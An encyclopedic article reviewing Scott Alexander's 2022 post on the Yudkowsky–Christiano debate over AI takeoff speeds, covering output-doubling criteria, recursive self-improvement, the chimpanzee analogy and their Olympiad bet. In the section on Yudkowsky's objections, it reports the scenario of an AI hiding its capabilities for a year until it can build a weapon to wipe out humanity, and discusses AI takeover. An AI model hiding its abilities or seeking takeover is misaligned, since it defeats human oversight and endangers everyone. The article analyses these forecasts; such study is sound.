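# Scott Alexander's 2022 review of the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate on AI takeoff speeds

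## The dispute before Alexander's post, 2008 to early 2022

Writers on artificial intelligence use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence on the world. Some who expect a takeoff think it will last years and show up plainly in economic statistics, while others think it could be over in months or days. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the best-known form of this dispute on 4 April 2022, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

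Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had followed the argument as a reader since 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, expects AI to become overwhelmingly powerful very suddenly. Paul Christiano expects AI's power to grow quickly but visibly. He worked at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center.

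### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued Christiano's side before Christiano did. He debated Yudkowsky in late 2008 in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor to believe the plan, and offered Douglas Engelbart as the nearest real case. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers were tools of this kind, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the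 team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he applied similar reasoning to the whole economy, arguing that if large systems improve smoothly, the world economy, a system of systems, should improve most smoothly of all.

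Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case lacked what mattered, which was largely "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's laboratory did not. Hanson answered that he saw no more cumulative advantage in AIs than in human teams of toolmakers.

Hanson, like Yudkowsky, expected upheaval. As Haggstrom (2013) summarised the two positions, Hanson expected people to copy human brains into software and run the copies cheaply, which would quickly transform the labour market and the economy. Yudkowsky expected an AI to build a smarter AI, which would build a smarter one again, until within weeks or even hours the result could take over the world. Much of their quarrel was over whether one small system could outgrow everybody else, which is how Hanson later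 defined foom in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*.

Brain emulation then made little progress while machine learning advanced a great deal. Hanson's particular forecast became much less interesting, and Christiano took over arguing the gradualist case.

### "Takeoff Speeds" and the output criterion

Christiano published "Takeoff Speeds" in February 2018. He argued that before anybody builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, and that its effects on economic growth and military power will be almost as large. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker systems had already transformed.

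Christiano based this argument on investors' incentives. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasoned, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum for an AI that could only transform the world, and to collect the profits in between. He therefore described slow takeoff as the view on which AI has a larger impact *sooner*. Yudkowsky objected to that wording because the impact comes sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects later, counting from today.

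Christiano made the claim testable by stating it in terms of world output, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. By his definition, takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

Output that doubles every T years grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year. Alexander put the present doubling time at about 25 years, which is growth of 2.8% a year. Doubling in eight years takes 9%, in four years 19%, in two years 41%, and in one year 100%. So "slow" takeoff asks the world economy to grow for four years at nearly seven times its present pace. Two invented growth paths show where the line falls:

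| Year | Path A: growth | Path A: output | Path B: growth | Path B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 10% | 110 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 20% | 132 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 25% | 165 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 30% | 215 | 5% | 115 |
| 5 | 50% | 322 | 10% | 126 |
| 6 | 100% | 644 | 100% | 252 |

Path A meets the criterion because output more than doubles over the first four years, before the first one-year doubling in year six. Even so, the change would feel extremely abrupt to anyone living through it. Path B fails because output grows only about 23% in the best four-year stretch before the jump.

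AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked the rule against estimates of past world output and found only two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4,000 BC without first having doubled over a 4,000-year period, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, though the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution followed the rule. This history favours Christiano, but the earlier exception coincides with the beginning of farming, and people who expect an AI takeoff at all expect a change at least as large as farming.

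Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely, but he told Alexander in conversation that he still gave a fast one a probability of about one third.

### The 2021 conversations

Yudkowsky's full reply came three years later, in a chatroom. Between September and November 2021, he and his colleagues held a series of typed conversations with other AI researchers and forecasters. MIRI (2021) began publishing the logs in November and described them as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". On 14 September, Yudkowsky went through "Takeoff Speeds" passage by passage. Christiano joined that evening, and the two argued past midnight. They continued the following week with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI timelines, and returned to the subject in October and November.

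In the first of these logs (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepted the criterion as a test and said the world would fail it. He expected growth to continue at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". (Christiano put actual growth at 3 to 4%.) He did not expect a phase of 30% or 3,000% growth.

One of his reasons was regulation. He argued that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little. Flawless machine translation would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration, and laws that already stop people from building houses will also stop AIs. Christiano answered that AI could help produce factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines in quantity. Some governments might refuse all this, but he thought it improbable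 that every government would. Yudkowsky pointed out that the whole developed world rejects open borders without needing to coordinate.

This argument supports Yudkowsky less than it first appears to. It explains why output might lag behind what AI can do, but Christiano could be wrong about output for that reason and still be right that the technology advances smoothly.

Yudkowsky's other reason concerned the technology itself. He argued that a design containing 95% of the ideas in a later design need not have even 10% of its impact. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and now has a tenth of Amazon's value, and which cryptocurrency came a year before Bitcoin, used nearly all the same ideas and carried a tenth of the transactions. He also cited the gap between chimpanzees and humans, the first nuclear pile, and AI that improves AI, which Alexander later discussed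 at length.

Christiano replied that he had no strong view about shares of a technology and that his claim was about what systems can do. He argued that if the final system can foom in a day, then years earlier some system could have done it in a month, and that one would have gone first. Yudkowsky thought this assumed a world without secrets, in which nobody can spend a billion dollars on the right path to powerful AI unless someone else has already spent a hundred million on it. He read history as showing that important inventions often come from areas that large investors have overlooked. Christiano agreed that neglected areas produce jumps. He attributed the sudden success of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, partly to a large laboratory moving into a problem that had previously attracted very little investment. But he expected such jumps to become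 rare once a technology matters enough for everybody to invest heavily in it.

The following week, in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky framed their difference as whether advanced AI is more like an innovation or like a performance measure over a whole industry, and Christiano accepted the contrast. Yudkowsky also granted Hanson's 2008 point that world output is among the smoothest series known, but drew the opposite lesson. He argued that so many separate bottlenecks constrain output that AI will barely affect it until AI can bypass the economy altogether.

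One problem with the criterion is that it requires several conditions, each of which can fail. Engineers must be able to build AI that can double world output in four years without leading to superintelligence in that time. Somebody must choose to build it, firms must use it across many industries, and regulators must let them. Yudkowsky complained of "extra burdensome assumptions". If five conditions each had an 80% chance of holding and were independent, all five would hold only 33% of the time. They are surely not independent, since AI good enough to cause a boom also gives firms a reason to adopt it and governments a reason to permit it, so the true figure would be higher. The objection still has some force. Another problem is that the world can fail to meet the criterion without any foom, for instance if growth climbs to 15% a year and stays there.

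Output is also an insensitive measure of AI capability. If AI makes half of a $100 basket of goods ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and if it makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs almost exactly $50. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do therefore changes the measured total by about a tenth.

Besides output, Christiano was willing to measure progress by revenue, by the quality of work a fixed budget buys in a given field, or by how fast the computing power needed for a task falls. In the comments under the published log, he offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose.

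Yudkowsky and Christiano could hardly find anything to bet on. Yudkowsky described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Both stories begin with current trends continuing, so both men forecast the next few years by extending those trends. If both give an event an 80% chance, its happening doesn't help an onlooker judge which of them understands AI better. Regulation further limited what they could bet on. Sudden profits had been the obvious choice, but Christiano's main discovery from the first night was that Yudkowsky did not predict that someone would come out of nowhere with a hugely profitable AI product, even though he thought someone might come out of nowhere with an AI that ends the world.

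The best candidate for a bet that night was a year of 10% growth in world output before any catastrophe. Christiano thought it very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. He said such a year was compatible with his model, though he would count one caused by AI in Christiano's favour. But Yudkowsky could have collected on the bet only at the end of the world, while Christiano could have collected at any time, and they stopped for the night without agreeing to it. In a later exchange in the comments, they found one question, about a mathematics contest, on which their probabilities were far apart.

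Christiano thought the failure should count against Yudkowsky. If a view makes no distinctive forecasts, he argued, its holder cannot keep citing past surprises such as AlphaGo as evidence for it. That seems a fair rule for judging forecasters, but it leaves open whether AI progress will in fact jump. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano could publish his own forecasts for the next five years and earn the credit without an opponent.

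### Why takeoff speed matters

The speed of takeoff affects how people should prepare. In a slow takeoff, Alexander explained, researchers can test systems slightly below human level, see how they behave and involve governments before the danger peaks, so they need not get everything right in advance. But many companies and states will shape the outcome through the usual disorderly competition, with nobody in charge, so someone who expects a slow takeoff should put more work into steering them. In a sudden takeoff, researchers have no chance for trial and error and must have the theory of alignment ready before the first dangerous system exists. Whoever builds that system controls what happens. Someone who expects this should put more work into solving the technical problem ahead of time.

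Jailbreaks, for example, are tricks that get a language model past its safety rules, and developers now patch them in the next version. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, points out that in a fast takeoff developers might have to close every such hole before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely. Some writers value the visible period enough that they would give up time now to lengthen it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for this trade (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad human-level ability).

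Christiano called the basic danger of misaligned AI nearly independent of takeoff speed, conceding only that a fast takeoff makes early preparation more useful. Yudkowsky doubted that watching AI improve gradually would help much. He observed that governments had let drug regulators keep working slowly through the Covid pandemic, and he expected governments to respond no better to alarming news about AI.

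## What Alexander argued in April 2022

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* was the third post in Alexander's series on Yudkowsky's disputes with other researchers. Alexander retold Yudkowsky's scattered argument with Christiano as if it had all happened at once. He commented on most of the arguments as he reached them and named a winner near the end.

Alexander began with Christiano's side. He attributed the expectation of weaker precursors partly to common sense and added that technology usually develops this way. He also showed a chart of British output on which the Industrial Revolution looks like part of one smooth curve.

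Yudkowsky's general answer was that progress can be smooth on some measure while the effects people care about arrive suddenly. Alexander illustrated this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

Alexander then divided Yudkowsky's objections to the output criterion into two "contingent" ones, which could hold even if the technology improves smoothly, and two "fundamental" ones, in which Yudkowsky denies that it will.

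### The four objections

The first contingent objection was regulation. Yudkowsky had said, apparently in earnest, that AI might end the world before ordinary people could own self-driving cars, because the cars need government approval and a hostile AI does not.

The second was that AIs may hide what they can do. Alexander imagined an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would wipe out humanity. Its best plan is to act less capable than it is for a year, which makes growth look disappointing during that time. Yudkowsky had made a related argument in the log of his first night of debate with Christiano. He argued that an AI able to conceal 95% of what it was doing would still hold back, but one sure of concealing everything would act.

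Alexander did not try to refute either objection. However, his example shows less about deception than it seems to. An AI whose IQ doubles every six months goes from 50 to 800 in two years, which is too fast for a four-year doubling of output even if the AI hides nothing. Deception would matter more if AI improved more slowly, but then the AI would have to hold back for longer, and so would every rival system.

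Alexander described two fundamental objections. One is that steady scaling can cross a threshold. By his figures, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, yet only the second step led to mathematics and spaceships. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had about a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) as GPT-2. Perhaps most steps of that size bring modest improvements, but one produces an AI that conquers the world. The other objection is that great inventions often depend on a missing idea; the Wright brothers, for example, did not succeed by quadrupling the wingspan of a failed plane.

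### Chimpanzees and humans

Alexander examined the case of chimpanzees because Yudkowsky and Christiano kept returning to it. About seven million years of intermediate steps separate chimpanzees from humans. He dated evolutionary history from the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago, and AI history from the Dartmouth conference, which he put in 1955. Scaling the seven million years to AI history gives 7/500 × 67 years, or a little under one year, for AI to go from chimpanzee level to human level. A chimpanzee-level AI probably could not double world output, so this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's criterion.

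Alexander called the comparison forced, and the result depends heavily on the starting point. Counting from the first primates, roughly 65 million years ago, gives about seven years, which is long enough for a four-year doubling. Counting from the first life, some 3.5 billion years ago, gives seven weeks.

Christiano admitted that the case was awkward for him. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so their brains held an overhang, unused potential that a small change could release all at once. Alexander compared this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When the chief executive creates one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies, by contrast, want useful products from the start, so they should make such gains along the way.

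Christiano also argued that the more plausible this explanation is, the less the case can prove. In an invented example, if there was a 50% chance that evolution would neglect these skills and then acquire them suddenly even with intelligence being an ordinary technology, the jump from chimpanzee to human could at most double the odds that intelligence is inherently jumpy. If the chance was only 5%, the same jump could multiply the odds by twenty. Much of the disagreement over chimpanzees is about how large this chance is. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few awkward data points often deserve a low prior probability.

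Yudkowsky conceded that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for generality, and that they were already doing so with GPT-3 and with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned many Atari games. But he thought the human case still showed something about what is possible. Human brains evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet they turned out to be able to build nuclear plants. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so he argued that a small addition to a chimpanzee must be enough to open up a huge number of fields at once. He referred readers to a more quantitative treatment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his 2013 paper on how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent.

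Alexander was "sort of okay" with this move from analogy to mechanism, but he complained that Yudkowsky kept bringing up chimpanzees, which someone who wants to avoid analogies should stop doing. Christiano convinced him not to give the chimpanzee case much weight.

That seems right about timing, because we can infer little about a company's schedule from evolution's. But it doesn't rule out a small change that opens many fields at once. Alexander wrote that if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, AI companies will make it, but they can only make it once somebody has found it.

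He was similarly unimpressed by the historical comparisons, which he called "reference class tennis", in which each player answers the other's analogy with a new one. One player might argue that AI takeoff will be slow because computers took decades to become useful, and the other that it will be fast because nuclear bombs could destroy a city on the day they first worked. Alexander jokingly added that AI is like a turtle because it comes in a hard case, and like a tiger because it is dangerous. Yudkowsky favoured comparisons with Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo and AlphaFold (DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures), while Christiano favoured the agricultural and industrial revolutions, chess engines, ships and world output. Alexander thought both were trying to avoid the game but neither quite managed it, and he named no winner.

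Christiano did have a rule for deciding which cases counted against his view. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he said he is surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost. AlphaFold 2 counted against him only if it met that standard, and he guessed that its value was fairly small.

### Self-improvement

Alexander thought this was the subject Yudkowsky most wanted to discuss. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky had imagined minds running a million times as fast as human ones, doing a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Human engineers were then taking about a year and a half to develop each generation of computing hardware. The faster minds would need 47 seconds if thinking were the only constraint. Alexander gave the figure as 0.000015 years, which is ten times too long, and he expected other constraints to take over before that point. But the example explains why Yudkowsky distrusted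 growth curves that human minds had produced.

Christiano answered that some AI will be mediocre at improving itself before any AI is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with the analogy of a nuclear pile. Its multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off, and there is a "very huge gap" in behaviour between a factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. He thought the mediocre stage might last a month, or even an hour.

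Alexander said this comparison confused him. A nuclear pile loses neutrons, but he saw no equivalent loss in an AI, so he reasoned that any AI that can consistently improve its own intelligence is already "critical" in some sense.

In a simple model that helps test both claims, each improvement triggers k more in the next round. The total, including the first improvement, is 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1.

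| k | Total from one improvement | Rounds for the number per round to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | never |
| 0.99 | 100 | never |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | never |
| 1.001 | no limit | 693 |
| 1.1 | no limit | about 7 |
| 2 | no limit | 1 |

Yudkowsky was right that a tiny change in k separates a process that dies out from one that never stops. AI research does have something like neutron loss. If each discovery makes the next one harder, k can fall below 1 and progress peters out, even though nobody loses the earlier gains. Alexander raised this effect a few paragraphs later, when he asked whether an inventor who has already made the easiest improvements would find the next one more slowly.

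Even past the threshold, the speed of growth depends on how long each round lasts. At k = 1.001, doubling takes 58 years if a round lasts a month, nearly two years if it lasts a day, and under twelve hours if it lasts a minute. The top rows of the table also support Christiano's position, because if k rises gradually, people will see AI multiply the value of each discovery by ten and then by a hundred before the process becomes self-sustaining.

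*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes the point about time more generally. It uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. It shows that, however large the gain in each round, capability cannot grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Christiano also pictured rounds that shrink in this way. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he described AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubling its speed again after perhaps six months, and again after three. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into twelve months. In practice something would stop this, since experiments and training runs take time, but the example shows how abrupt a continuous process can be. Christiano nevertheless called Yudkowsky's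 threshold models "bonkers" and offered to bet against them.

Alexander preferred to explain Yudkowsky's view without the pile analogy. He imagined Elon Musk moving his mind into a computer, becoming immortal and tinkering with his own brain. The first improvement might take years. An AI as intelligent as Musk need not wait that long, because its developers could run it on more hardware the next day. Once it was well beyond human level, it might make discoveries very quickly, just as a first-rate mathematician could advance mathematics by centuries in a world where only people of average intelligence had worked on it. And if humans can get from the crude programs of around 1970 to superintelligence without becoming smarter, there must be a great deal to discover at a given level of intelligence.

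### Can AI do part of the research?

Alexander then answered on Christiano's behalf that even weak AI can contribute to AI research, if that includes a researcher programming faster with Codex, OpenAI's 2021 model for writing code. As AI improves, each breakthrough needs less human labour. A breakthrough will need only a thousandth of an hour of human labour before it needs none, so removing the last human will not make much difference.

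Alexander considered two replies that Yudkowsky might make. The first was that no AI can do two thirds of groundbreaking research, because only a fully general AI can do any of it. Alexander thought this was wrong, since interns in some laboratories do much of the work but need a brilliant professor for certain problems. The second was that AI will pass through the intermediate levels in hours or days. He rejected this too, because Codex had probably made research a little easier and superintelligence was clearly not a few days away.

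The interns are weaker evidence than Alexander suggested. As humans, they already have the general intelligence that Yudkowsky thought was decisive. Chimpanzees lack it, and laboratories don't employ them as researchers. Codex is a better example because it also lacks general intelligence, but its abilities were modest at the time. Christiano had said in September 2021 that it was "still not useful", though he expected coding assistants to improve steadily until they sped up programming a great deal.

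If AI does two thirds of the work instantly and humans do the rest at their old speed, research goes three times as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Research would visibly accelerate well before AI did all of it, as Christiano expected, but most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few per cent.

Alexander's broader complaint was that Yudkowsky had to assume many gaps in AI's usefulness. AI would help a little, then better AI would bring no further benefit for a long time, and then superintelligence would appear. He compared this to walking a thousand miles across a gently sloping plateau. A huge cliff might be just out of sight, but expecting one requires more evidence than expecting the slope to continue. Even if the walker has already passed three cliffs, Alexander argued, it isn't natural to expect a bigger one within the next mile.

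This is a good argument against expecting a cliff soon, but a weaker one against ever reaching a cliff. If cliffs occur at random, at a rate of three per thousand miles, the chance of one in the next mile is 0.3%, but the chance of at least one in the next three hundred miles is about 59%. Christiano can reply that Yudkowsky needs a cliff larger than any before it.

### Smooth benchmarks and sudden abilities

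Alexander found the live conversation "kind of disappointing", because both men were on their best behaviour and spent most of the time trying to work out where they disagreed. He mentioned the mathematics bet they eventually settled on and suggested moving slightly towards Yudkowsky's view if AI succeeded.

Alexander was more interested in the comments under the log. Yudkowsky regarded the GPT models as surprisingly sudden, but the forecaster Matthew Barnett pointed out that they had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. Barnett estimated that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend.

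Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, answered that the trend's continuation was surprising, because each technique improves along an S-shaped curve and then stalls. A long trend therefore continues only if somebody finds the next technique in time. Alexander compared this to the technology industry, whose profits kept rising because smartphones and online retail took over from personal computers. He thought Gwern had a good point but that it didn't undermine Christiano's position, since progress was still gradual and predictable.

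Gwern's other objection, which was harder to answer, was that nobody could have predicted which perplexity score would make a model useful, or what it would be able to do at that score. Alexander imagined a score that improves by one point a year, with an AI that is useless at 80 but can take over the world at 79. Yudkowsky called the gradualist argument a shell game, in which people point to a smooth line and then expect the important abilities to develop smoothly as well. He wrote that somebody who had watched other planets develop AI might know where on the line the dangerous abilities appear, but that we have not watched any.

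Christiano called this "totally bogus". He again offered forecasts and invited Yudkowsky to propose something better if revenue, jobs and benchmarks were the wrong measures. Barnett added that researchers do study how perplexity relates to practical performance. In a Google paper on chatbots, human ratings of the replies' sensibleness and specificity had tracked perplexity almost linearly. Barnett acknowledged that arithmetic might be an exception.

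Both descriptions can fit the same facts. If a skill improves steadily with scale but developers make each model a hundred times larger than the last, the skill can go from almost absent to impressive in a single release. Christiano had similarly said in the log that he expected usefulness to rise smoothly, with the size of each step depending on arbitrary decisions about when to release a model. Yudkowsky's point about warning still holds, because a trend that looks smooth afterwards is little help to people who do not know which point on it is dangerous.

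### The verdict

Alexander's verdict was "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". The evidence he gave for it was audience opinion, though the phrase alone sounds like a ruling on the arguments. People favoured Christiano's side ("absolutely") but had moved towards Yudkowsky's since the debate ("directionally").

Alexander's first piece of evidence was Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), a public forecasting question that uses Christiano's criterion. Forecasters gave it a 69% chance, down about four points after the debate. That favours Christiano and almost matches Christiano's own view, since he gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance. The timing suggests that the debate changed some minds, as Alexander inferred, but does not prove it. The question is also biased in the same way as the growth bet from the first night, since nobody can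 collect points if the world suddenly ends.

The second was a survey by Rafael Harth, a commenter who asked readers of the first log where they stood before and after reading it. On a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median moved from 5 to 7. These results match those from Metaculus only in direction, though Alexander called them similar. The median reader began in the middle and ended on Yudkowsky's side, which contradicts the first half of the verdict.

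The survey also had only 35 respondents, all of whom had chosen to read a long technical log and then look through the comments. The mean moved much less than the median, from 5.2 to 6.06. The log was lopsided, with Yudkowsky spending hours attacking Christiano's essay while Christiano mostly tried to find something to bet on. Another commenter asked why anyone would have expected readers to move towards Christiano, who had made almost no arguments.

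The verdict "Paul absolutely" is based on one forecasting question. Alexander's own comments support it better than the survey does, because he sided with Christiano on the chimpanzee analogy, on partial automation and on the need for positive evidence of a sudden jump. But he did not give a probability of his own.

Alexander left it to a commenter called Raemon to address whether any of this should reassure people. Raemon thought Christiano's world might be more frightening, because in a smooth takeoff nobody can plan a decisive intervention by assuming that the balance of power will stay the same until it is time to act. Fairly unintelligent systems could also kill everyone before a self-improving one exists, and people who solve that problem will still have to face the self-improving one.

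Alexander ended by advising people to prepare for both kinds of takeoff. He thought the field lacked ideas more than other resources, so anyone with a good idea for either kind should pursue it. He said people should worry about which kind was more likely only in the few cases where preparing for one takes away from preparing for the other.

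## Replies, the settled bet and Alexander's later views

In a long comment thread on Alexander's blog, several readers returned to AlphaGo, which Yudkowsky counts as a jump. One accepted that a chart of playing strength would look continuous if it covered only DeepMind's programs between 2014 and 2018, but repeated the complaint that somebody can always find a smooth measure afterwards. Another added that small steps inside a laboratory look like one big step to the public. A slow takeoff might therefore give governments little warning, since they can use the extra time only if the laboratory tells them what it has.

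A commenter questioned whether the nuclear bomb was really a jump either, since the firebombing of Tokyo killed roughly 100,000 people and the two atomic bombs together killed between 100,000 and 200,000. The example can support either side, because the atomic bomb was hardly a jump in deaths per attack but was an enormous one in deaths per bomb, since the Tokyo raid took hundreds of bombers.

A better argument for Christiano came from a commenter who objected to comparing AI with individual geniuses, because research groups and whole disciplines improve a technology together. An AI would therefore have to replace an undergraduate assistant, then a postdoc, then several members of a laboratory, then the whole laboratory. Humans would work beside it throughout and would know roughly how far it had progressed. This argument doesn't establish how long each step would take, which was what Yudkowsky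 disputed.

Other commenters did discuss how long a takeoff would take. One pointed out that making a new chip takes about a month, so even an AI that instantly learned everything from each result could only try again monthly. Someone replied that one recent chip took 89 days to produce, but its engineers learned in much shorter cycles by working in parallel. A commenter who does AI research expected human-built chip factories to limit the pace, since new ones take years to build and human-level AI would probably arrive before AI was in charge of building them. These delays are good reasons to doubt a fast takeoff that needs new hardware, but they matter less if an AI can make large software improvements that run on existing chips.

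Some readers rejected the whole exercise. One compared it to asking a doctor to diagnose cancer from a blurry photograph, when the sensible course is to order tests. Others replied that nobody knew what the tests would be. Another reader did not expect world output to double in four years or in one, and complained that a debate between an extreme position and a more extreme one makes the milder one look moderate. That is a fair warning about Alexander's verdict, which compares two people who both expect AI to transform the world and is little help in judging whether it will.

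The post also led people to return to the original conversations. One result was *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its writer first met the debate through Alexander's post, called his account "incredibly clear and informative", and wanted to write something similar about other discussions in the series. The writer found the logs hard to decipher, partly because the participants kept talking past each other.

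Three days after the post, Metaculus opened a question on Christiano's companion forecast about eight-year and two-year doublings. Two better-known pieces from June 2022 were part of a wider argument about Yudkowsky, not replies to Alexander. Christiano responded to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster with a list of agreements and disagreements, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel wrote about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, given his forecasting record.

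### The Olympiad bet

Alexander wrote one paragraph about the bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and admitted he had not worked out how it connected to takeoff. At the IMO, school students have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve six problems in total, each worth up to seven points. The score needed for gold varies by year.

The bet grew out of the comments under the first log, in November 2021. A commenter mentioned that Metaculus gave about an 8% chance that by 2025 AI would meet the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. Yudkowsky replied that his own estimate was at least 16%. He then noticed that the challenge required developers to release the AI as open source before the contest, and said he would stand by his estimate of the chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

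Christiano at first ruled out an AI gold medal by 2025, but after looking up old problems and medal thresholds he raised his estimate to 8%, the same as Metaculus. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms that February. The bet covered any olympiad from 2022 to 2025 and required the AI to exist before the contest. Christiano gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, defined as problem 6 unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, in which case it was problem 3. He put bronze or silver at perhaps 20% and said that neither would change his mind about anything.

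The gap between 8% and 4% reflects how he thought an AI might win gold. Solving four or five problems can be enough, some olympiads contain several that suit a machine, and the AI would get four attempts. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, thought the gap should be larger. The commenter noted that in 2015 a purpose-built program might have scored 35 points on the five easier problems without being close to solving the sixth.

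The two men staked epistemic credit, measured as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for the actual outcome. Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16/8) = 1 bit for a gold. Christiano would earn log₂(92/84) = 0.13 bits for no gold, which he rounded to an eighth. An onlooker who had trusted them equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, or Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one. By his own probabilities, each man could expect to gain about a twentieth of a bit.

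Christiano invited Yudkowsky to raise his probability to claim more credit. At 32%, a gold would have earned Yudkowsky 2 bits and a failure would have lost him 0.44. Yudkowsky did not change it. A commenter said that doubling trust was far too strong a response to a question neither man had studied much, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano basically agreed and moved his advice about weights to a footnote.

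Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold would change his views:

- His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would go from 25% to about 40%.
- His probability of a hard takeoff would go from 30% to about 50%, because a gold would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the smooth scaling of machine learning does.
- He would take it as a sign that he had been too confident about the future in general.

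He would raise his figure by less if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problems. Going from 30% to 50% is a large change, since it implies that a gold is 7/3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that isn't. To be consistent, he would have had to lower his figure if no AI won gold, but only to about 28%.

Yet Christiano thought the bet tested very little of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. He had never worked on theorem proving, and both men were optimistic about similar methods for it. The field had hardly any trend to extrapolate, and it had attracted too little investment and had too little economic value to test his arguments about investment. These limits make his planned update on hard takeoff look rather generous.

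It also bothered him that he held the unusual position. A commenter guessed that most people in deep learning would put the chance above 16%, and another reader put it at 30%. If most did, a gold medal would count in favor of optimism about deep learning, which many people shared without expecting a sudden takeoff.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had also looked for a bet on something that Christiano's view made likelier, but failed to agree on one. In the comments, Yudkowsky listed events he thought likelier if Christiano was right, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano did not expect either before the dangerous period. He instead proposed a bet on four consecutive years of automation-driven economic growth above 10% before 2045, which he gave a 25% chance. Four years at 10% compound to 46%, well short of a doubling,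 and he admitted that this bet, like their earlier one on growth, gave Yudkowsky little chance to collect.

### The result

Google DeepMind came close in 2024. Its systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold, but took up to three days on some of them. They solved problem 6, but it did not count as the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

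Before the 2025 contest, Christiano commented on the Manifold betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to explain when he would concede. The AI had to solve enough problems for gold completely, with no partial credit, and had four and a half hours each day for that day's three problems. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. He preferred "before the IMO" to Yudkowsky's looser "end of 2025", to which he would have given a probability of about 10%. The market was at 45% at the time.

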